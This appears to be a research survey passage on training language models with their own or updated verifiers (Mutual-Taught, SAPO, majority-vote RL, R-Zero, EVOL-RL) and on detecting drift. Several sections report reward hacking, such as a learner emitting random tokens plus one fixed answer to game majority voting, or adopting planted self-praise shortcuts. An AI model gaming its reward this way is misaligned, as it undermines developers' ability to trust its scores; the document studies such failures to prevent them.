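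Shi and colleagues' method, Mutual-Taught, is closest to the fourth column. It trains the learner with DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model, then retrains the reward model on new pairs that always label the updated learner's answer as better than the previous learner's. This needs no human labels, but it assumes that the update improved the answers. If the reward model overrates confident summaries, the updated learner will write more of them, and retraining on the new pairs will make the reward model rate them even higher.

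Mutual-Taught raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first update and 54.1% after the second, with one update of the reward model in between. DPO with a fixed reward model reached 33.6%, 43.4% and 47.2% over three rounds. But Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after the first update, before the reward model had changed, so other differences, such as the learning rate and the choice of which saved copy of the model to keep, must account for part of its lead.

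Shi and colleagues got better evidence by using each version of the reward model to train another learner, Mistral-7B, for one round. The win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model and 46.8% with the final one, so the reward model's improvement carried over to a learner it had not trained with. On RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. GPT-4 judged the learners' answers throughout, so the win rates would not reveal a bias shared by GPT-4 and the reward model.

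Shi and colleagues use several safeguards. After each round, they keep the copy of the learner that most often beats the previous learner on 2,000 prompts, and they stop if the best copy wins less than 60% of the time. They drop training pairs in which the current reward model strongly prefers the older answer. They also restart the reward model from its original weights each round, which limits how much drift can build up in its weights. The other safeguards depend on the reward model's scores, so a learner that exploits the reward model would pass them easily. Shi and colleagues warn of over-optimization if the rounds continue without limit.

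*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses known answers to correct the verifier. The verifier scores each step of a solution, and a sharp drop in the score marks the likely first mistake. The learner then continues the solution several times from that step and from the one before it. A step counts as correct if any continuation from it reaches the known answer. The corrected labels train a new verifier, which ranks the solutions for the next set of pairs. Training uses ORPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model and also fine-tunes on the chosen answers.

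They also measured how often a verifier's labels disagreed with these checks, combining verifiers and learners from different rounds. These are the disagreement rates on school mathematics, in per cent:

| Verifier | Learner | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 54.5 |
| Round 1 | Round 3 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| Round 3 | Round 3 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 51.4 |

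The retrained verifier disagreed less often, by four to seven points. The old verifier did only slightly worse with the newer learner than with the learner from its own round, so the table is better evidence that more training improved the verifier than that the old one had gone stale. All the combinations judged the same solutions, so the test leaves out changes in the learner's answers, the main reason a verifier would go stale. The checks also depend on the learner, so disagreement may have fallen partly because the two models had become more alike.

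Using the verifier improved the learners modestly. After three rounds, the Llama learner solved 34.2% of the test problems with the verifier, compared with 32.8% when Chen and colleagues dropped it and used only the known answers. The Qwen learner solved 41.6% with the verifier and 40.7% without it. With a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right, both learners did slightly worse than with no verifier. Chen and colleagues didn't test a frozen verifier, so we can't tell from these results whether the gains came from updating it.

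In a third project, *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a seven-billion-parameter learner and retraining a reward model that scored each step of a solution. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger outside model, labelled the learner's latest solutions for training the reward model, using about 7,500 queries per round. The learner's average on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 62.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, and the reward model also got better at finding wrong steps. As with SAPO, part of the gain may have come from running more rounds. The outside labels keep the reward model from following the learner freely, but it can learn DeepSeek-V3's mistakes, which more rounds would not correct.

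Tu and colleagues also used the answer key to find wrong answers that the reward model had scored highly. They paired these, as rejected answers, with high-scoring right ones. In a single round, this raised the same learner's average from 62.8% to 64.0%, but it made no difference for a three-billion-parameter learner. The method targets the answers that a learner would otherwise exploit, and the reward model can stay frozen.

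*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model that is updated between rounds. In each iteration, developers collect new preferences on the latest learner's answers, retrain the reward model and train the learner again. The paper simulated the human preferences with a "gold" reward model, whose labels were correct by definition. Over-optimization shrank from one iteration to the next as the trained reward models came to match the gold one, but it never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three iterations. Restarting the learner from the original model each time was the most reliable choice, though it left less room to optimize. These results come from reinforcement learning with simulated preferences, and real labels would contain errors.

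Developers therefore have a strong reason to update the verifier when they can get fresh labels from outside the loop, even for a small share of the answers. Without those labels, retraining adapts the verifier to the learner's new answers but gives it no new information about which ones are right. In that case, freezing the verifier and stopping after a few rounds is probably safer, and it also makes scores from different rounds easier to compare.

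## What happens when the model is its own verifier

When a learner labels its own answers, every update to the learner also changes the verifier. The learner may grade its answers one at a time, or it may answer a question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Either way, it tends to approve the mistakes it makes most often. Training on the approved answers makes those mistakes more common, so the next batch of labels contains more of them. The verifier's bias can therefore grow during training, whereas a frozen verifier pulls the learner towards a bias that stays fixed.

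### Pseudo-labels and drifting facts

Self-training is much older than language models, and *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) traces it to 1965. In its usual form, pseudo-labelling, a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, labels a much larger set itself and trains on the result. Suppose an image classifier calls huskies wolves with 80% confidence. After training on its own labels, it might do so with 95% confidence, and a filter meant to remove low-confidence labels would let the mistake through. Researchers call this confirmation bias and have long known that it makes self-trained models overconfident.

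Programs that collected facts from text had a similar problem, called semantic drift. Such a program might start with a few names of fruit, look for phrases that often appear around them, and use those phrases to find more names. If "apple" leads it to the phrase "shares in", the program will add some companies to its list of fruit. The companies will then lead it to more business phrases, which will lead it to more companies.

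### Collapse without selection

A model can also get worse by training on its own output when nobody selects the answers. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. Over generations, the model's output becomes less varied and rare content disappears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that developers can avoid this by keeping the real data and adding the generated data to it.

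Keeping earlier data limits how much error builds up. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 real measurements, generates 100 new ones around that estimate, estimates again, and repeats the process. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds as much error variance as the first estimate had, so after ten rounds the variance is 11 times the original. If the model keeps all the batches, the second moves the estimate by only half its error, the third by a third, and so on. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original, which is 1.56 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

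The errors in this example are random and have no preferred direction. Similarly, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that when a language model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero. They tested this by having a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 3,000 questions and train on all its answers, for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became more confident. On the fifth of test questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

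They traced most of the extra confidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common sampling setting that cuts off unlikely tokens. When they removed both, the model's output stayed equally varied, although they ran that version only once. A model can therefore train on its own output without becoming sharper. Selecting the answers it already favours does sharpen it, because the selection pushes every update towards those answers.

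### When selection helps

Selection can also prevent collapse, if the verifier is good enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive how good it has to be for a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited generated data. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The breakdown point is

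p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The trained classifier is perfect if p is below p* and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. The condition p < p* is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, meaning more correct labels than wrong ones survive the filter.

With no filter, the breakdown point is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 0.75, so training can work even when most of the original labels are wrong. But if the verifier is the model that made the labels, it may keep wrong labels about as often as right ones, which returns the breakdown point to about 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the verifier keeps or drops each example independently, which is unlikely when one model makes the same mistake on many related questions.

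Feng and colleagues also measured how well a model could select among its own answers. They trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices and had it list 50 candidate answers for each matrix. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth. The candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2% of the matrices, so the model often failed to pick out a good answer it had produced.

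A stronger outside model doesn't always select better training data, though. When Feng and colleagues trained on news summaries written by Llama-2, the summaries that Llama-2 itself selected gave better results than those that Llama-3 selected.

### A learner that grades its own answers

Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024) is the best-known version that uses preference pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four answers to each prompt, graded its own answers out of five, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its rankings of answers agreed slightly more often with human rankings.

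The model's answers also became more than twice as long. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may reflect length rather than quality. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would last. Most later work on longer loops uses reinforcement learning and majority votes on questions with short final answers, where errors are much easier to count.

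### Majority-vote training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer scored 1 if its final result matched the most common result and 0 otherwise. They trained it on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets.

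At its best, the learner was about twice as accurate as before training. On two training sets, it roughly matched a learner trained with the answer key. On the third and hardest, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), accuracy rose as fast as with the answer key for 400 to 600 updates and then fell. The majority-vote score jumped at the same time. The learner had begun to write essentially random tokens, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

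This behaviour gets the highest possible score under the scoring rule, because if all 32 answers to every question are "1", they all agree and each scores 1. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse on an easier training set after more than two passes through the data.

Several changes prevented or delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the best version of the learner by stopping early, using labels for 1% of DAPO to decide when. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities avoided reward hacking for three passes through the data. They also took all the majority votes from the original model before training began and never updated them, which made training stable and about as effective.

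A learner can't change a stored label by changing its answers, and giving one fixed reply to every question would match very few labels. A frozen scorer, however, judges whatever new answers the learner writes, so the learner can still exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the score was the model's own confidence. The learner exploited a frozen copy of the scorer after about 100 updates, while a copy that changed with the learner lasted for the full 150. In longer runs elsewhere, the changing version collapsed too.

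### Sharpening towards the majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the later losses by one mechanism, which they call sharpening. With the current learner as the reference model, a fully optimized update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Real updates also raise these odds, but by less.

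Suppose that on one question the learner gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers 25% of the time. If each update under majority voting doubles the odds of the most common answer, the wrong answer's share grows to 57%, 73% and 84% over three updates, while the right answer's share falls to 25%, 16% and 9%. If the right answer had started with 40%, it would have gained just as quickly. Majority voting therefore helps on questions where the most common answer is right and hurts on the others.

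He and colleagues prove that the learner's answers to each question converge on whichever answer was most common at the start. The proof assumes the majority answer never changes, so it doesn't cover the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which the majority answer must have changed on almost every question.

To test the idea, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on one problem at a time, using the learner's confidence as the score. Training changed whether the learner's most likely answer was right on only three of 25 problems. On the other 22, the learner became more confident in its original answer. The effect on other problems was less predictable. When they trained it on six problems where the top-scoring answer was usually wrong, again one at a time, two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right. Sharpening can apparently help on one problem while reinforcing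 a mistake on another.

On the full DAPO set, they compared majority voting with four scores based on the learner's confidence. All five improved the learner at first and then made it worse, but in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but training collapsed after about 1,000 updates even with the most stable settings they found. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates, while the score the learner was training on kept rising.

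### How wrong labels can give right rewards

Majority voting can work well even when most of the labels it produces are wrong. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues trained models on the unlabelled test questions themselves, which is called test-time training. Gupta and Joshi report that only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems.

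The two figures differ because a label covers a whole question, while a reward covers one answer. If the majority answer is right, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the learner gets an incorrect reward in only two cases: when it gives that wrong answer, which scores 1, and when it gives the right answer, which scores 0. All other wrong answers correctly score 0. If a share m of the answers match the wrong majority and a share a are right, the share of correct rewards on that question is

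1 − m − a

Since 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were correct, m + a must average about 13% on the questions with wrong labels. The learner's answers to those questions were so widely scattered that even the most common one made up only a small share.

Training removes this protection, because it concentrates the answers. If the share of right labels stays at 37%, the share of correct rewards changes like this:

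| m + a on questions with a wrong label | Correct rewards overall |
|---|---|
| 13% | 92% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 37% |

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in *CoVerRL*, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B on majority-vote labels. About 70% of the labels were right throughout, but the share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. By the same formula, m + a on the wrongly labelled questions rose from about 17% to about 67%.

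The rewards were also less helpful than the 92% figure suggests. Most of the correct rewards were zeros for uncommon wrong answers. On a wrongly labelled question, every answer that scores 1 is wrong, and GRPO gives such answers more weight when they are rare. If 10% of the answers match a wrong majority answer, each gets an upward push nine times as strong as the downward push on each of the others, including the right answer. Correct rewards alone therefore can't explain the gain from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of it may have come from the kind of improvement across questions that He and colleagues observed.

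Preference pairs would lose most of this protection from the start. If the chosen answer always matches the majority and only 37% of the labels are right, only 37% of the chosen answers are right. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, so a large number of correctly rejected answers can't outweigh the wrong chosen ones.

Small test sets seem to be safer for another reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems, the learner soon settled on one answer per problem. All its answers to a problem then scored the same, which left it nothing to learn from, so training stopped having much effect before any collapse. With a large training set, there are always more questions on which the learner's answers still differ, and it can raise its score on all of them at once by giving the same answer to every question.

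### Loss of variety

Accuracy can rise while the learner loses the ability to reach some right answers. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by majority vote on a standard set of mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, the average accuracy of a single answer (pass@1) rose from 10.0% to 12.1%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among 16 (pass@16) fell from 32.4% to 23.2%.

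When they trained on the AIME 2024 problems themselves, both measures ended at 16.7%, or five of the 30 problems. The learner got those five right every time but no longer wrote a right answer to any of the other 25, so no verifier could have selected one. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

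Zhou, Liang and colleagues propose a remedy, EVOL-RL, which adds a bonus for unusual reasoning. Answers that match the majority score between 0.5 and 1, and the rest score between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, answers with more unusual reasoning score higher. They also adjusted the training to keep the learner's output varied. With the same training problems, pass@1 on AIME 2024 reached 20.7% and pass@16 reached 47.6%. The bonus can't overturn a wrong majority, because any answer that matches the majority still outscores any that doesn't. But it slows the loss of alternatives, so a later vote might produce a different majority.

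### When the model also writes the questions

R-Zero, a 2025 method, removes the outside questions as well. One copy of a model writes questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each of them several times and trains on its majority answers. If p is the share of answers that match the majority, the question earns

1 − 2·|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for being too similar to other questions. A question on which half of the answers agree earns the full point, and one with 90% agreement earns only 0.2. This keeps the questions difficult, but it also favours questions on which the majority label is a weak guide.

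According to the original R-Zero paper, 79% of the majority labels were right in the first round and only 63% in the third. The solver was therefore learning from less reliable labels as training went on, though it had not necessarily got worse, because the questions had also become harder.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth, so a developer who stopped after three or four rounds would have seen only improvement.

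A little human data helps. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave the question writer a few human-written examples to imitate and mixed labelled questions into the solver's training. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% on nine tests with R-Zero, 55.1% with this method and about 2,300 labelled examples, and 56.7% with about 11,600. A model trained on the full set of 232,000 examples scored 56.0%.

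### When the labels get better

The labels a model makes for itself don't always get worse. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes EasyRL, which starts with 2,000 fairly easy labelled mathematics problems and 18,000 harder unlabelled ones. The model first trains on the labelled problems. It then answers each unlabelled problem twice and, if the two answers agree, keeps that answer as the label. If they differ, it reconsiders them, and it leaves the most uncertain problems for a later round.

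Over three rounds of EasyRL, the share of correct labels on the unlabelled problems rose steadily. A seven-billion-parameter learner's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 38.5% to 45.3%, then 46.6%, then 50.6%, compared with 43.3% after training on the easy problems alone. The last gain is weak evidence, because six questions on the two smallest tests account for over 90% of it. The rise in label accuracy is more important here, because R-Zero's label accuracy fell. Unlike R-Zero, EasyRL keeps the labelled problems in training throughout and postpones the questions on which its labels are least reliable.

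Pan and colleagues got a similar result without any labelled problems. In CoVerRL, the model that answers the questions also learns to judge solutions, accepting those that reach the majority answer and rejecting those that reach the least common one. A question stays only if the model accepts most of its majority solutions. The share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of rewards remained correct. Some of that rise could come from dropping hard questions, but the model's first answers also became more accurate than with majority voting alone, by 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points on average for three models.

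This can work because a wrong majority answer on one question doesn't prevent the judge from learning from the others. If most majority answers are right, the judge can learn what sound solutions tend to look like and use that to reject some unsound ones. It would help much less with a mistake that appears throughout the training set, because its training labels would contain the same mistake.

Wu, Yang and Sun show theoretically how a model can improve by training on its own labels without a filter. They study linear regression with more weights than data points. The first model learns from noisy data, and each later one learns from the previous model's predictions on new inputs. Every round removes some of the noise left over from the original data, but also some of the real signal.

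In their simplest version, the signal lies along one direction, in which the inputs vary s times as much as in any other. The error due to lost signal after t rounds is

r²s · (1 − (s / (s + τ))^(t+1))²

where r² is the strength of the signal and τ is the number of weights divided by the number of data points, minus 1. The error due to noise shrinks by a factor of about 1 + τ per round. With s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and a noise variance of 4, the errors are:

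| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From lost signal | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 3.07 |
| From noise | 4.04 | 2.05 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Total | 4.07 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 3.11 |

The total falls for three rounds and then rises, even though no verifier has biased the labels. A stronger signal direction would increase the number of useful rounds. A language model trained on selected answers is a very different system, so we can't use the table to predict when the model's accuracy will peak.

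### Small amounts of outside checking

A loop can get much of the benefit of an answer key from checks on only part of its output. In one method that Gupta and Joshi describe, the learner's majority answer counts only if a program can prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For one model, the average score over nine tests was 35.40% with this method and 35.56% with a full answer key. The proofs are reliable, but a model must first translate each question and answer into Lean, and it can make mistakes. In a test of this pipeline, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

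Another option is to buy labels for some of the questions. In an experiment by Wang and others, cited by Gupta and Joshi, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the developers targeted them, but not if they chose the problems at random. The difference may come from how many wrong answers the labels correct. In one study, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of the MATH-500 problems. With 1,000 such problems, 200 labels bought at random would correct only about 52 of the 260 wrong majority answers, and the other 148 would confirm right ones. Perfect targeting would correct 200. Real targeting has to rely on signs such as a narrow majority, so it would miss problems on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

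An unreliable verifier can be useful too, if it only adjusts the vote. Liao and colleagues used a tool-based verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving extra weight to the answers it approved beat plain majority-vote training on all 15 combinations of model and test, while discarding the answers it rejected made results worse. Suppose seven answers agree on a wrong result and five on the right one, and the verifier approves one of the seven and two of the five. If an approved answer counts as five votes, the right result wins by 13 to 11. Discarding the rejected answers would leave only three, so one mistaken approval would have far more influence, and many questions would have no answers left.

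It may be safest to keep an unreliable verifier's verdicts out of the reward. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier to find mistakes by having it imitate the comments it made when it was given a reference solution. They froze this verifier and used it to comment on the learner's attempts. The learner revised its work after each comment, and the reward depended only on whether its last answer matched the known one. A bad comment could waste an attempt, but the verifier's approval earned the learner no reward.

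The experiment started with an eight-billion-parameter learner that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. After training with the comments, its first attempts on hard problems, made without a verifier, were right 47.7% of the time, up from 36.7%. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 tries, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%.

Training with the learner's own comments raised first-attempt accuracy on both groups of problems combined from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the comments came from the trained verifier. The method still needs a known answer for every training question.

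## How to detect drift during training

A learner can get worse at the intended goal while its loss falls, its verifier score rises and its accuracy on the training questions improves. The DPO loss does not account for which answer is right, and the verifier score also rises when the learner triggers more of the verifier's mistakes. Accuracy on the training questions is a closer measure of the goal, but a learner can improve on those questions alone, as Lin found on MMMU.

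Choosing the checkpoint with the highest verifier score can also mean passing over a better, earlier one. In a reinforcement-learning run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and had fallen by update 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

A gap between the two scores doesn't prove harm, though. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which leaky programming tests raised the training score by 8.37 points but hardly changed held-out accuracy. A developer needs the true score to tell whether a gap reflects harm.

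### What to measure

The true score should come from held-out questions and a grader that played no part in training. The verifier's error rates also need to be measured again on fresh samples, because they change as the learner's answers change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the learner's own answers at the start and end of training. Suppose a person grades 200 right and 200 wrong answers, and the verifier accepted 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The gap between these acceptance rates, J, is 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.68. In a loop that trains on pairs, the grader should also check a sample of the chosen answers, because picking the top-scoring answer favors answers that the verifier scored too high.

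Rewording the model's answers and scoring them again is a check that takes fewer resources. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model was trained against another model that scored its reasoning steps. When the researchers reworded the trained model's answers, it lost 43% of its gain in score, so much of that gain apparently depended on phrasing.

To check whether the model's answers are losing variety, a developer can sample 16 answers to each question and track the share of questions with at least one right answer. This share can fall while average accuracy rises. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, is a poor substitute. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on random rewards with and without clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Entropy fell with clipping and rose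 without it, and accuracy could improve in either case.

Answer length is easy to track but hard to interpret, because better answers are sometimes longer. Tests on other tasks are more informative, provided they have fixed answers or a trustworthy grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter learner with a judge that gave a bonus for one planted feature, such as self-praise. After training on instruction following, the self-praising learner's score on a strict test of that skill fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, which another language model judges, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

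A comparison with the starting model can also miss harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bonus. With a planted bonus for certain phrases, it reached 44.4, which was still an improvement on the starting score but about two-thirds less than the gain without the bonus.

### A schedule for each round

The schedule below draws mainly on Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol. They wrote it to make published results comparable, so the stopping limits here are suggested defaults. A change is "clear" if it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

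| Measure after each round | Stop if | Copy to restore | Has anyone tested it as a stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score on held-out questions | It falls clearly below the best earlier round | The one with the best true score | Yes, in majority-vote training |
| Verifier's two error rates, and the share of chosen answers that are right | False positives clearly rise, or the share clearly falls | The last one before the change | No |
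| Share of questions with a right answer among 16 | It clearly falls, even if average accuracy rises | The last one before the fall | No |
| Average answer length | It jumps by a quarter with no gain in true score | None until someone has read the answers | No |
| Two or three unrelated tests | Any score clearly falls | The last one before the fall | No |
| Thirty random answers, read by a person | Several share the same trick | The last one without the trick | No |

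The "yes" in the first row refers to Shafayat and colleagues' early stopping, for which about 170 labels were enough because the collapse was so large. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested a different rule that stopped training when an automatic detector found signs of reward hacking. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this rule gave better results than a penalty for moving away from the reference model. GPT-4 judged the results, so they don't rule out a flaw that GPT-4 shares.

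The protocol also has steps that a developer needs to do only once, before training, such as recording the verifier's exact version and settings, trying to trick it with empty or adversarial answers, and checking whether the learner has already seen the test questions.

Comparing each round's accuracy with the best earlier round detects drift better than comparing it with the starting level. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), which reports the same five-round experiment as Zhang's paper, counts the rounds before accuracy drops more than one point below the starting level. By this measure, the learner without a verifier didn't fail until round 3, although its accuracy had peaked in round 1, and the slight decline with an answer key alone didn't count as a failure.

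Restoring an earlier copy of the model also means restoring its reference model and deleting the pairs collected since that copy was saved. Resuming training with the same frozen verifier would probably repeat the drift, so the developer should repair the verifier first or keep the restored copy as the final model.

Long rounds need checks partway through. In nearly all of Wang and colleagues' hacked runs, use of the planted shortcut surged within 100 updates of its first clear appearance. The shortcuts that appeared earliest, at updates 68 to 116, had been about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Self-praise, which had been more common in poor answers, appeared after update 450.

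### How many questions a true score needs

Suppose a learner gets about half the held-out questions right, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.5 percentage points. If the old and new copies answer separate sets of questions, each needs about

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.015² ≈ 17,000 questions

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Each 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. If both copies answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one copy gets right affect the comparison. If q is the share of such questions and d is the drop, the test needs about 7.85 × q / d² questions in total, which is about 3,500 for q = 10% and 7,000 for q = 20%.

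Most published tests are much smaller. These are the smallest drops, in percentage points, that a same-question comparison has an 80% chance of detecting:

| Held-out questions | 10% of outcomes change | 20% of outcomes change |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 200 (Lin's MMMU test) | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,500 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The first row shows the number of examples that *AutoRule* (2025) used to watch for reward hacking during training. In a sample that size, 1.5 points is about two examples. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points.

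Checking after every round makes a false alarm more likely. With ten checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. A stricter level of 0.5% per check brings that chance back to 5% or less but raises the number of questions needed from 3,500 to about 5,900.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable when developers repeatedly use it to choose between models. Suppose ten copies of the learner are equally good, and any two differ on 10% of 500 questions. The copy that scores highest will beat the average by about 1.5 points through luck alone, so a developer who reports that score will overstate the result. Avoiding this requires a second set that isn't used to make the choice. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers, tried 32 rounds of edits to itself and kept the four that did better on a validation set, with a separate test set that wasn't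 used to select edits.

### Did the labels cause the gain?

A real rise in the true score may have a cause other than the verifier's labels, such as the learner's practice with the answer format. A control run tests this by scrambling the labels and keeping everything else the same.

The simplest control is to swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did this with 5,000 pairs and also tested reversing every pair. If training on the half-swapped data gives the same gain as training on the original data, the ranking of the answers contributed nothing to the gain.

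When a loop pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, the verifier's scores also determine which two answers are paired, and shuffling after pairing doesn't change that selection. A stricter control shuffles the scores among all K answers to each question before pairing. This keeps the same questions and score margins, but the scores no longer carry any information about the answers. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) proposes a similar control because newly drawn random scores would have a different spread and different ties.

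*DeLoop* (2026) shows why the runs must also match in length. It used DPO to train an agent that often got stuck repeating the same actions, on pairs from the agent's own attempts. With 1,003 labelled pairs, the share of tasks with loops fell from 66.1% to 9.4%. With 877 random pairs and about the same number of updates, it was 69.5%. But after a single pass through the random pairs it had been 54.8%, so a shorter control run would have suggested that random pairs helped. The random pairs also contained different actions from the labelled ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing the actions from the effect of ranking them within each pair.

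The runs being compared should also have equal numbers of pairs. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, more samples also meant more pairs, so it was hard to isolate the effect of sampling. A developer should also repeat the comparison with another model family. Qwen models can improve without any useful labels, and 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a learner used a Qwen model.

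### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen's gain to clipping, which they say favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason by writing code that it doesn't run, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

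*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the test was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's rate on a newer test was zero. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data, and only correct rewards gave steady gains on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which studies Qwen's internal layers, also argues that training with spurious rewards helps the model retrieve stored answers.

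Part of the gain may come from a starting score that understates what the original model can do. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, so some of the training only undid the effect of the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement-learning papers, including one by Shao and colleagues. They compare the papers' starting scores with official or standardized ones and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

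Chen and colleagues dispute both the clipping and the contamination explanations. They calculate that clipping contributes at most about a seventeenth as much to the update as the rest does, and their Qwen runs often improved with clipping turned off. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's reasoning also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 updates, before training became unstable. The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems, because they note signs of contamination in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

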